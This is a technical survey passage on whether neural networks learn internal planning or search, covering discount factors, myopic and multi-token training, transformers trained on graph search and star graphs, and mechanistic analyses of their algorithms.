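A short training horizon can still produce farsighted behaviour if the reward for each action reflects its likely later effects. *MONA* (2025), a proposal for safer reinforcement learning, sets γ to 0 but rewards each action according to an overseer's approval, which can reflect those effects.

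### Discounting and sparse rewards

The most direct experiment would be to train agents on the same puzzle with different discount factors or reward spacings, then look for plans inside the agents. No published study seems to have done this, and the closest ones mostly measure performance.

*How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes raising the discount factor during training, so that an agent learns from near rewards first and distant ones later, which can improve learning. This is somewhat like a curriculum, except that the training horizon grows while the problems stay the same.

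*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) reports that conventional reinforcement learning did much worse with sparse rewards than with frequent ones across battle games, grid puzzles and simulated control tasks. But an agent that rarely finds a reward has little to learn from, so a low score doesn't show whether sparse rewards favour heuristics or search.

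One study, *From Sparse to Dense* (2025), did look at internal activations. Agents in a maze received sparse rewards, dense rewards, or one kind followed by the other. Activations took longest to settle in agents that received only sparse rewards, and settled quickly after the switch in agents that went from sparse to dense rewards. This measures how much the activations were still changing, so it can't distinguish an agent that plans from one that uses a heuristic.

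A better experiment could use existing methods. Bush and colleagues found that the readable map of future moves in their Sokoban agent mostly appeared early in training, so researchers could train many agents fairly briefly at several discount factors and probe each one. To test the effect of sparse rewards, they could remove the small rewards for individual boxes and keep only the reward for finishing the level. They would need to compare agents that play about equally well, because an agent that has barely learned the game may lack plans for that reason alone.

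### How much lookahead common tasks reward

Hubinger and colleagues' argument suggests that tasks with long horizons should favour search. A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, supports part of this. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n subgoals in a fixed order. Suppose an agent's success rate on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability P that an action has a given result, with an error of at most

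√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the agent is perfect and the chance is 50%, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. Agents that handle longer sequences must have learned more about how their environment works. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned how its environment works. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see their whole environment.

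An agent can know how its environment works without using that knowledge to plan, and Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show what an agent uses the knowledge for. In their small experiment, with 20 states and 5 actions, agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and their choices revealed the environment more accurately. They varied the amount of experience but not the length of the goals in training, so the extra data could explain both improvements.

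Many standard tasks seem to need less lookahead than one might expect. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9×9 Go, video games and simulated robot control. It used MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict the results of its moves and runs a tree search on those predictions. Programmers wrote the search, so the study measures how much lookahead is useful in these tasks, not whether a network learns to search.

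Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 moves, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulated moves the same. They used search only during training, then tested the network's choices without it. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Searching two moves ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper search helped in both. In Minipacman, a simple maze game with ghosts, deeper search made the agent worse.

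The way MuZero learns helps explain why shallow search works so well. When the search stops, it uses a learned estimate v of all the discounted reward still to come. Training pushes that estimate toward

z = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv′,

where v′ is the search's estimate n steps later. Information about distant rewards can therefore reach a two-move search through v. Hamrick and colleagues shortened the search but not the training horizon.

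The experiments also varied how many moves the search could simulate during training. Simulating more moves helped overall, but simulating too many hurt performance in many of the tasks.

On a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100, a version that looked only one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. A version that used the full search in training but not in testing reached 90.3. Only Go and Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed arm, benefited strongly from search during testing. The trained networks had evidently learned most of what the search provided, but the experiment does not show whether they did so by learning better heuristics or by learning to search internally.

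Hamrick and colleagues then trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With MuZero's learned predictions, up to 125 simulations per move helped very slightly, and more made performance drop sharply. Replacing the learned predictions with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the test mazes. Narrow training still hurt performance even with a good search procedure, because the search relied on learned estimates that did not carry over well to new mazes.

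In *Dynamic Planning Networks*, Tasfi and Capretz (2018) let an agent imagine one, two or three moves before each real move in a box-pushing game similar to Sokoban. The agent learned part of this search, which was choosing the imagined position to explore next. Three imagined moves worked best. Watching the agent, they saw patterns resembling breadth-first search and depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before trying another. However, few other patterns were possible with only three imagined moves.

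### Blocking the signal from later tokens

Language models usually learn by predicting the next token, but later tokens also affect what they learn to compute at earlier positions. When the model predicts a later token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and the earlier computations it relied on.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, blocked the second kind of adjustment using what they call myopic training. The model could still use earlier activations at later positions, but its errors there no longer changed how it produced those activations.

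They used myopic training to compare two explanations for why activations often contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that will help with later tokens even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help later. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but leaves breadcrumbs in place, so the performance gap between ordinary and myopic models shows how much pre-caching matters.

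Wu and colleagues first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position n contains a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1. The correct answer is

yₙ = zₙ[sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ)xₙ.

Computing ten sines at once when the switch is on would be hard for a small network. It can much more easily compute one sine at each position, store it, and add up the stored values when needed. Two-layer networks with ordinary training had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering 0.

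Linear probes found sin(10xₙ) at position n in the ordinary networks. The probes could not have computed it from xₙ, because the two have almost no linear relationship. The networks stored the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored values were never needed.

This result clearly shows that changing the training signal can change what a network computes internally. But it isn't evidence of planning, because the network only computes something for later use and doesn't consider alternative actions.

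Pre-caching mattered much less in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and its average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had an error of 5.33. Breadcrumbs therefore seem to explain most of the benefit of reading earlier activations.

In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. Wu and colleagues started with models that had already gone through ordinary training and continued training them in one of the two ways. Larger models may have relied more on pre-caching before the experiment began, in which case switching to myopic training would hurt them more.

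A small gap doesn't rule out planning, because myopic training still rewards any lookahead that helps predict the next token. If that token is the first move of a route, the model can search for the route before writing it.

### Predicting several steps at once

Other researchers have extended the training signal instead of cutting it. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) hid a random share of the text of each maze and its solution, and trained transformers to fill it in from the rest. The transformers had to predict distant steps of the route, and also earlier steps from later ones. In testing, they wrote the route one token at a time, as usual.

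The table gives the percentage of new mazes solved by networks with 8 million weights, trained on 100,000 mazes without loops.

| Maze size | Next-token training | Multi-step training |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 100 | 100 |
| 10×10 | 45.2 | 100 |
| 15×15 | 24.4 | 100 |
| 20×20 | 20.6 | 100 |
| 30×30 | 18.8 | 93.8 |

On another set of 30×30 mazes, where several routes led to the exit, a multi-step network of the same size solved 85.5%. For comparison, Nolte and colleagues cite a next-token network with 175 million weights that solved 19.3%, or 70.2% when it was also trained on the written steps of an A* search.

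A longer training horizon may not be the only cause of these large differences. The multi-step networks used a different transformer design from the next-token networks in the table. But Nolte and colleagues found that on 10×10 mazes, next-token training worked even less well with the multi-step design, so design probably doesn't explain the gap. A more serious possibility is that hiding different parts of the same maze each time gives the network more varied practice. Numerical precision also mattered a great deal, as storing position information with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the multi-step score on 30×30 mazes from 40% to 93.8%.

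The study measured only performance, and dead-end filling would solve every maze in the table without comparing routes. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of their networks in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained transformers to predict the next k tokens, with a separate output for each, and used only the next-token output in testing.

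On star graphs with two branches, next-token networks never scored above 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Networks that predicted one extra token reached 100%. Part of the reason is that next-token training gives the network the correct route so far, so after the first choice it can take a shortcut and follow the only link onward. Huang and colleagues removed this shortcut by using trees that fork at every point. Next-token networks then improved with more data, but predicting extra tokens still worked better in most cases.

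To find out why, they trained two-layer networks on paths with only a start, a middle point and a goal. With two-token training, the first layer learned to attend to the goal, and the second layer found the point that links to the goal. Networks of the same size trained on next-token prediction did not show this pattern.

The extra output reads directly from the first layer, and its correct answer is the goal, which is already in the prompt. The extra task only requires copying, but it trains the first layer to attend to the goal. In next-token training, the signal has to pass through the untrained second layer and pushes the first layer's attention elsewhere. Huang and colleagues proved this for a simplified network and found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs.

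So the benefit in this case did not come from practice at looking further ahead. Working back from the goal also avoids search in these trees, as in star graphs. Predicting extra tokens helped on harder problems too. In one, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. But the analysis of internal computation covers only star graphs, so it is unclear whether the networks trained on these harder problems learned to search.

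In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found that the task affected internal computation more than the training signal did. They measured how much information a network's activations before the first output token carried about its activations at later tokens. On an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth token. When the task was finding a path through a graph, it stayed high for later steps. Each pattern appeared with both next-token and multi-token training.

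Multi-token training raised accuracy on longer paths from 60% to 85% but lowered it slightly on shorter paths, from 92% to 88%. With both kinds of training, the early activations contained more information about a correct path that the network did not take than about a path that failed to reach the goal. The networks may have considered several routes, but marking which points connect to the goal could produce the same result. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the activations to test which explanation was correct.

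## Transformers trained to search random graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of one-way links between numbered points to find out whether they can learn to search within one forward pass, what training data they need, and whether larger networks learn it more easily. These lists lack the hint that position gives in a maze or on a Sokoban board, where a square close to the exit is often a good one to enter.

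### Naming the next vertex

Each problem consists of a graph, a start and a goal. The network receives the graph as a list of links in random order and has to name the next vertex (point) on a route from the start to the goal. The links never form a cycle. The vertices are numbered at random, so the network can't infer a vertex's position from its number. If several routes reach the goal, the first step of any of them counts as correct.

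*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a five-link example in which the start is 5 and the goal is 6.

```
2 → 3 → 6
    ↑
    5 → 4 → 1
```

The right path, 5–3–6, and the wrong path, 5–4–1, each have two steps. The lookahead L is the smaller of the two lengths, so here it is 2. Without the link from 4 to 1, L would be 1. A lookahead of 3 would require both paths to be longer. A single chain of any length has a lookahead of 1 because there is only one way to go.

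The task is also a simple form of logical proof, in which each link becomes a sentence such as "If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded". Saparov and colleagues repeated their experiments with sentences that used made-up words, again training from scratch, and got similar results.

### Three kinds of training graph

The main networks had six layers, a width of 16 and one attention head per layer. Unlike in most language models, each position could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Saparov and colleagues trained one network on each of three kinds of graph, with up to 41 vertices and 883 million examples. They generated new graphs throughout training and removed any that appeared in the test set.

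They call the first kind of graph naive. The program places the vertices in a line and gives each one between one and four incoming links from earlier vertices, most often one. These graphs rarely need much lookahead. Lookaheads above 6 are possible with 41 vertices, but Saparov and colleagues describe them as "astronomically unlikely".

The second kind is the star graph described earlier, with the number and length of chains varied during training. The network trained on these graphs did reasonably well on the third kind of graph but worse on naive ones. One likely reason is that following links back from the goal, which works in any star graph, often fails in a naive graph.

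The program for the third kind, balanced graphs, works in five steps:

1. Choose a lookahead L, with every value equally likely, and build a chain of L links from the start to the goal.
2. Attach at least one other chain of L or L + 1 links to the start.
3. Add a chain that leads into the start, if there are vertices to spare.
4. Connect any remaining vertices to the graph with up to three links in each direction, favouring vertices that already have many links.
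5. Shuffle the vertex numbers.

After the first two steps, the start is the only vertex without an incoming link, and every other vertex has exactly one. Steps 3 and 4 remove these regularities so that a network cannot exploit them. With 41 vertices, L can be at most 20, because two chains of 20 links and the start use all 41.

The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. This result also bears on what "task diversity" should mean. The naive program can produce any acyclic graph in which no vertex has more than four incoming links, but training on its graphs didn't produce robust search because too few of the problems required it. Balanced training worked because it made hard problems common and shortcuts useless.

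The three networks had the same design and number of examples, so they differed in little besides the type of graph they were trained on. But *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) notes that the published accuracies seem to come from the best run. They therefore show what accuracy each kind of training can produce, but not how often it does so.

### Merging what each vertex can reach

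Saparov and colleagues reconstructed an algorithm they call path merging. For each vertex, the network stores a set of vertices reachable from that vertex. In each layer, it takes a vertex at the edge of one set and merges that vertex's own set into the first.

The table follows vertex 1 in a chain of nine vertices, 1→2→3→…→9.

| Layer | Set merged in | Vertex 1's set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The link from 1 to 2 | 1, 2 |
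| 2 | Vertex 2's set: 2, 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Vertex 3's set: 3, 4, 5 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | Vertex 5's set: 5 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

The network does the same for all the other vertices in parallel, so vertex 5's set is ready when the network needs it for vertex 1. Each set reaches one step after the first layer, and this distance then doubles to two, four and eight. To choose a move, the network must find a neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal. In the five-link example, vertex 3's set contains 6 and vertex 4's does not, so the answer is 3.

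At this rate, five layers could cover 16 steps and six could cover 32. Yet the six-layer network trained on lookaheads up to 12 got no further than a lookahead of 14, apparently because many of its merges did not use the largest sets available. For example, if vertex 1 had merged with vertex 3 instead of vertex 5 in the fourth layer, its set would have ended at 7. A network with more layers than it needs can merge smaller sets some of the time and still solve every training problem.

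The sets can also record which vertices lead to a given vertex, which allows search backwards from the goal. Saparov and colleagues examined 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and found that the network trained on lookaheads up to 20 seemed to search backwards, while the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 showed a mixture of both directions. They suggest that the direction depends on the random seed, but the two networks also had different training data. With only one network of each kind, it isn't possible to tell which factor explains the difference.

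Path merging is search in the sense used here, because the network works out where several possible moves lead and picks one that reaches the goal. The search is limited in that the network never had to rank two routes that both worked, since any route to the goal counted as correct.

### A network that climbs trees

A transformer trained on simpler graphs learned a different method. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on binary trees of 16 vertices. In these trees, every vertex except the root has one incoming link, and no vertex has more than two outgoing links. The network received the links, the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and wrote out the path from the root to the goal. It had six layers and 1.2 million weights. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000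 new trees.

The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies each edge's start node to the position where the edge's end node appears. Each later layer uses these copies to move from the current node to its parent, so the network can trace back five levels in one forward pass.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced an attention head's output with its output for a different tree. They chose trees that had the same vertex at the level the head was supposed to reach. If the account was right, the replacement would not hurt the model's performance, and it barely did for paths of up to five links.

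For longer paths, the network also climbs from other vertices at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at positions whose original content it no longer uses, such as commas, then joins them to the piece that ends at the goal. Replacing the stored pieces with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

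The last two layers contain a fallback heuristic, which favours neighbours of the current vertex that aren't dead ends. It helps when the goal is too far away for the other methods. The network therefore combines a reliable procedure with a heuristic, which can't be inferred from its 99.7% score.

Climbing a tree requires no search, because there is only one way up from each vertex. This method works well on small trees but would fail on balanced graphs, where a vertex can have several incoming links and the goal can be 20 steps away. Training on balanced graphs therefore ruled it out. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upward, and they saw signs of small variations with other orders.

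### Larger graphs and wider networks

Saparov and colleagues next trained networks with eight layers and a width of 16 on balanced graphs of increasing size. They counted a run as successful if it reached 99.5% accuracy on its training problems within 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of successful runs fell toward zero. Frydenlund interprets their results as showing a success rate below 20% for graphs with more than 40 vertices.

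Too few layers can't be the reason, because a graph of 50 vertices has a lookahead of at most 24, and eight layers of path merging could cover at least 64 steps even if the last layer only produced the answer. Too little training may be part of the reason. The network that was nearly perfect on 41-vertex graphs had seen almost four times as many examples, in batches four times as large.

In a second experiment, Saparov and colleagues kept the graphs at 31 vertices or fewer and varied the networks' width, with four seeds for each width. The error plateaued at a high level for a long time before the successful runs learned the task. Wider networks reached this plateau sooner, but width had no clear effect on how much training they needed to get past it.

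They conclude from this that increasing the size of transformers will not lead to robust search, and that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training. The evidence is too limited for such a broad claim, because they varied the networks' width but not their depth, and the networks were tiny compared with language models. They also concede that "much larger" models might acquire the ability, and that a curriculum or a design that repeats its layers might help.

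Another weakness is that four seeds could rule out a dramatic benefit from width but not a moderate one. Suppose a wider network doubles the chance of success, from 30% to 60%. With four runs of each network, the wider one would still fail to produce more successes than the narrower one in about 29% of experiments. The small-addition experiments described earlier needed hundreds of seeds to show a gradual improvement with size.

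The difficulty with larger graphs is better established than the conclusion about network size. Saparov and colleagues saw the same difficulty in networks designed more like current language models, in which each position takes input only from earlier ones, although they used just two seeds. Frydenlund independently found that success also became rarer as star graphs grew, and that it varied between seeds. His networks used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and trained on 100 million examples.

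Frydenlund attributes the success on balanced graphs to their mixture of short and long problems, which acts like the hidden curriculum described earlier. Researchers disagree about how much of this mixture a network needs. Experiments with a single fixed depth test this directly.

Frydenlund doubts, however, that planning makes these tasks hard. In one experiment, his networks first had to list the two ends of each chain in a star graph as a pair. They learned which vertices were first and which were last, and how to put one group in order. But they usually couldn't match a first vertex with the last vertex of the same chain, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the full task. Matching them only requires following links, with no choice to make. He therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

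This may also explain part of the plateau. Balanced training includes many problems with a lookahead of 1 or 2, so even a partial search should improve a network's score. If networks still get stuck for a long time, the hard part may be learning to follow links through a shuffled list, which they must do before they can compare routes.

Results for larger language models are mixed. In 2025, Rameshkumar and colleagues found that the reasoning models of the time did almost perfectly on an existing graph benchmark that needs little lookahead, but failed abruptly once problems needed enough lookahead.

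### Writing the search out

A network that can output intermediate steps doesn't have to complete the search in one forward pass. Saparov and colleagues tested two ways of generating these steps.

The first was depth-first search, which returns to the most recently visited vertex with an unexplored link when it reaches a dead end. The network received the graph and the vertices visited so far, and had to output the next one. For example, suppose the graph has the links 8→4, 4→1, 8→3, 3→6 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. After visiting 8, 4 and 1, the search reaches a dead end and must go back to 8, so the next vertex is 3.

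Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size tested, since each step needs only a fixed amount of computation. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples here, but no less computation.

The networks also had trouble when the search had to go back past many vertices. This is rare in randomly generated problems, just as naive graphs rarely need much lookahead. Saparov and colleagues helped networks go back further than they would otherwise have learned to by inserting blank tokens at random between the visited vertices in the training examples, but this did not solve the problem with larger graphs.

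Their other method, selection-inference, divides each step in two. The network first selects a visited vertex that has an unvisited neighbour, then names one of its unvisited neighbours. In the example, it would select 8, then name 3. Four-layer networks again struggled as graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn the task more easily on graphs of up to 45 vertices.

Networks did well at the first half, selecting a vertex, but in large graphs they did poorly at the second, naming its unvisited neighbour. The second half looks easier, because it only requires finding a link that leaves a known vertex and checking whether its other end is on the list of visited ones, with no lookahead. The result supports Frydenlund's suspicion that at least some of the difficulty comes from finding links in a long, shuffled list.

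### What different depths allow

Some of these limits have a mathematical explanation. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, published in November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi proved that a one-layer transformer needs far more capacity than a two-layer one for depth-first search. They define capacity as the product of the number of attention heads, the width, and the number of bits used for each value. On graphs with N vertices and many links, one layer needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as N², while growth of N log N is enough for two layers. Doubling N therefore quadruples the first requirement but only slightly more than doubles the second.

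This is because the beginning and end of a link appear at different positions in the input. In a one-layer network, the position that produces the answer has to collect information from the ends before the network has connected them to their beginnings. It must therefore keep some information about every link, and a dense graph has on the order of N² links.

In a two-layer network, the first layer can copy the start of each link to its end, as in the tree-climbing network. The second layer finds the links that leave the current vertex and cancels the ends already visited. It also gives a weaker score to the vertex the search came from, so the network goes back only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

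Ma and Sojoudi also describe networks with k layers that can look ahead before each written move. Before choosing an unvisited neighbour, such a network checks whether the goal is within a horizon of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps of the current vertex by way of that neighbour. If no neighbour passes the check, it carries on with ordinary depth-first search.

| Layers (k) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
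| Horizon (L) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |

Connecting the links, gathering immediate neighbours and choosing the move take three layers, which leaves k − 3 layers to double the distance. The formula describes one particular construction and is not an upper limit. The six-layer network trained on balanced graphs handled lookaheads of up to 20, while the construction reaches only 9 with six layers. The check establishes only whether the goal is close enough, and if several neighbours pass, the network takes the first in a fixed order, so the route may not be the shortest.

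Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, determining which vertices in a graph with two-way links are connected. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, they proved that a simplified transformer with L layers (L is not the lookahead here) can solve this perfectly for distances up to 3^L, and no further if its weights can't be negative. The distance triples with each layer because, once the vertices within r steps of each vertex are known, the next layer can detect an overlap between the sets for two vertices 2r steps apart, and copying one vertex's set to the other adds another r steps. Trained networks with two and three layers were reliable up to distances of 9 and 27, as predicted.

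*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) also reports a similar limit, in networks that follow a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps. A three-layer transformer was perfect at three steps but scored 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five. In theory, it could manage four steps only if the facts came in a suitable order, and it could not manage five.

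### When training finds the algorithm

A network may learn a heuristic even when it has enough layers to carry out an algorithm. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 vertices, and the transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. In graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, connected vertices are at most 9 steps apart, but the transformers almost never got every pair of vertices right, and adding layers did not help.

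The networks had partly learned to count links. In a random graph, two vertices with many links usually belong to the same connected group, so this heuristic often gives the right answer. Ye and colleagues showed mathematically how the training data affect it. If two connected vertices are too far apart for the network to trace the path, only the heuristic can produce the correct answer, so every such example strengthens it. Examples of unconnected vertices with many links weaken it, because the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

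They then removed all training graphs with distances above 9, and the same two-layer design learned to handle the separate chains. Including a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm. Training graphs could also be too easy. A one-layer network with a limit of 3, trained on distances up to 2, learned to trace paths but did not extend the method to longer distances. It did best when trained on distances up to exactly 3.

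This complicates the idea that tasks requiring more lookahead favour search. Such tasks may favour search up to the distance a network can compute, but beyond that they can favour heuristics. But that limit does not explain why networks failed on large balanced graphs, since those networks had enough layers for path merging.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that training can find depth-first search under favourable conditions. They fixed the first layer of a two-layer network and trained only part of the second. The training data were written searches on a single small graph, with its vertices renumbered in every possible way. Each search visited every neighbour of a central vertex in turn, returning to the centre after each one. These searches were enough for the network to learn a procedure that works on every graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16-vertex graphs, the network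 eventually chose valid moves at all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs.

The starting weights mattered too. If all the trainable weights start equal, the result can depend on a technical convention, and under one common convention the network never learns to go back. Ma and Sojoudi avoided this by starting some weights slightly smaller than others.

Two other proofs concern trees. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that even a one-layer transformer can learn to write out paths in a tree and can do the same on new trees. This is compatible with the N² result, because a tree has fewer links than vertices. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers an agent that has to discover the tree by moving through it. The agent trains on trees one level deep, then on trees two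 levels deep with most of its weights frozen. The paper proves that this simple curriculum teaches the agent depth-first search, which it can also use on deeper trees.

In all three proofs, the network writes its path or moves one step at a time. None shows that training will find path merging or the lookahead check in Ma and Sojoudi's deeper networks. The analysis by Ye and colleagues comes closest because their networks trace connections within one forward pass, but those networks only have to recognise that a path exists, not choose a move.

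## Star graphs that require one fixed number of planning steps

Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs mixed short problems with long ones. With star graphs, an experimenter can leave out the short problems and make every training problem require the same number of steps.

### A choice with no clues nearby

A star graph has a central start and k branches of m points each. The network has to name the first point on the branch that ends at the goal. In this made-up example, k and m are both 3, the start is point 7 and the goal is point 2.

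```
      5 --- 9 --- 1
    /
7 --- 3 --- 8 --- 2
    \
      6 --- 4 --- 10
```

The network doesn't see the drawing. It receives a shuffled list of links,

9–1, 6–4, 7–3, 8–2, 5–9, 4–10, 7–6, 3–8, 7–5,

followed by the start and the goal. The right answer is 3.

Nothing near the start favours 3 over 5 or 6. Each of them appears twice in the list, once with the start and once with another point. The points are numbered at random, and the branches are equally long. Only the full chain 2–8–3 identifies the answer. A network that has traced it only from 2 back to 8 still has three equally good candidates.

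Every path, right or wrong, has m steps, so the lookahead as Saparov and colleagues define it is exactly m. Xu and colleagues call m the planning depth. An experimenter can raise m without adding any easier problems, or raise k to add wrong paths without changing the depth.

### The Clever Hans shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star graphs to test whether networks can learn to plan by predicting the next token. They trained a small transformer, a larger one pretrained on ordinary text, and Mamba, a recurrent design, each on 200,000 graphs of a single shape. The networks had to write out the whole route, 7–3–8–2 in the example.

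All of them failed on new graphs of the same shape. They found the right route about 49% of the time with two branches, 20% with five and 8% to 10% with ten, about as often as picking a branch at random would.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the shortcut mentioned earlier, in which a network given the correct route so far only has to follow the next link. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. To confirm that the networks used it, they supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. In graphs with up to ten branches, the networks followed that branch to its end at least 95% of the time, regardless of where the goal was.

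The correct route, read backwards, lists the steps a network needs to trace from the goal to the start. Once the network can predict the later points with the shortcut, training on those points no longer teaches it to trace the route, and only predicting the first point still requires tracing.

Learning from the first point alone is hard because the network gets no useful feedback until every step is right. Suppose each step of the trace could use any of ten operations, only one of which is right. Four steps allow 10⁴ combinations and six allow 10⁶, but in each case only one combination does better than guessing. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the problem shrinks to ten options if the network tends to use the same operation at every step. A network that repeats a single block has that tendency built in, but a transformer with separate weights for each layer does not.

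They tested this explanation by changing the training. The table gives the percentage of problems that the larger transformer solved. The depths are one lower than in the original paper, which counts the start as part of each branch.

| Branches | Depth | Next-token | First point only | Dummy tokens | Reversed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
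| 5 | 4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

In the "first point only" condition, the network never had to write the rest of the route, so the shortcut was unavailable, but it still did no better than guessing. The task is therefore hard even without the shortcut, and the shortcut uses up the feedback that would have made it learnable. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports that the first point is difficult to learn in isolation.

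The proposed remedy, teacherless training, replaces the visible part of the answer with identical dummy tokens, so the network has to work out every point from the graph. With this training, the larger transformer solved most of the graph shapes. It learned the later points of a route before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked back from the goal. The small transformer solved only the simplest shape, and Mamba solved none. Writing the route backwards made the task easy for nearly every network, because each point has only one way to go in that direction.

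Later training methods have also helped. As described earlier, Huang and colleagues solved two-branch star graphs by training networks to predict one extra token. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token training failed on the largest of four star graphs, which had five branches, while training a network to rank tokens by how soon they will appear succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every shape tested, using networks that also learned to predict their own next internal state.

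### Is next-token prediction to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the failure might extend to harder planning tasks, such as writing a story whose ending must be decided before its opening. Two papers by Frydenlund challenge this suggestion.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, first repeated the experiment with two million training graphs and eleven runs per condition. No run learned the task, even when the network had to output only the first point. When he then kept the links of each branch together and in order, and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded. He later pointed out that this order introduces a shortcut, because the answer always appears a fixed distance before the goal in the list of links.

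Frydenlund's 2025 paper has a better test. He kept next-token training and shuffled links, but hid or replaced some of the correct points the network would normally see during training. Some runs then learned the task on small graphs.

His explanation is that hiding points creates easier versions of the problem. In the example, a network that has to predict 8 without seeing 3 must trace back one link from the goal, while predicting 3 requires two. Training therefore includes short traces that the network can extend. He concludes that the failure is weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. The original task is hard to learn because it is so minimal that it contains no easier parts to learn first.

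### One depth and one answer

Xu and colleagues removed the Clever Hans shortcut by asking networks only for the first point on the correct branch. They trained each network on a single combination of k and m, and the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. The graphs had 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 branches, with depths starting at 3.

Their main network was a transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs for up to 500 passes. They also fine-tuned, or further trained, language models that had already learned from large amounts of text: four of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4 with prompts alone. In the main tests, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

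Xu and colleagues' rescaled accuracy, on which guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, is called skill. For an accuracy a,

skill = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill score of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The score can be negative if the network outputs points that are not neighbours of the start.

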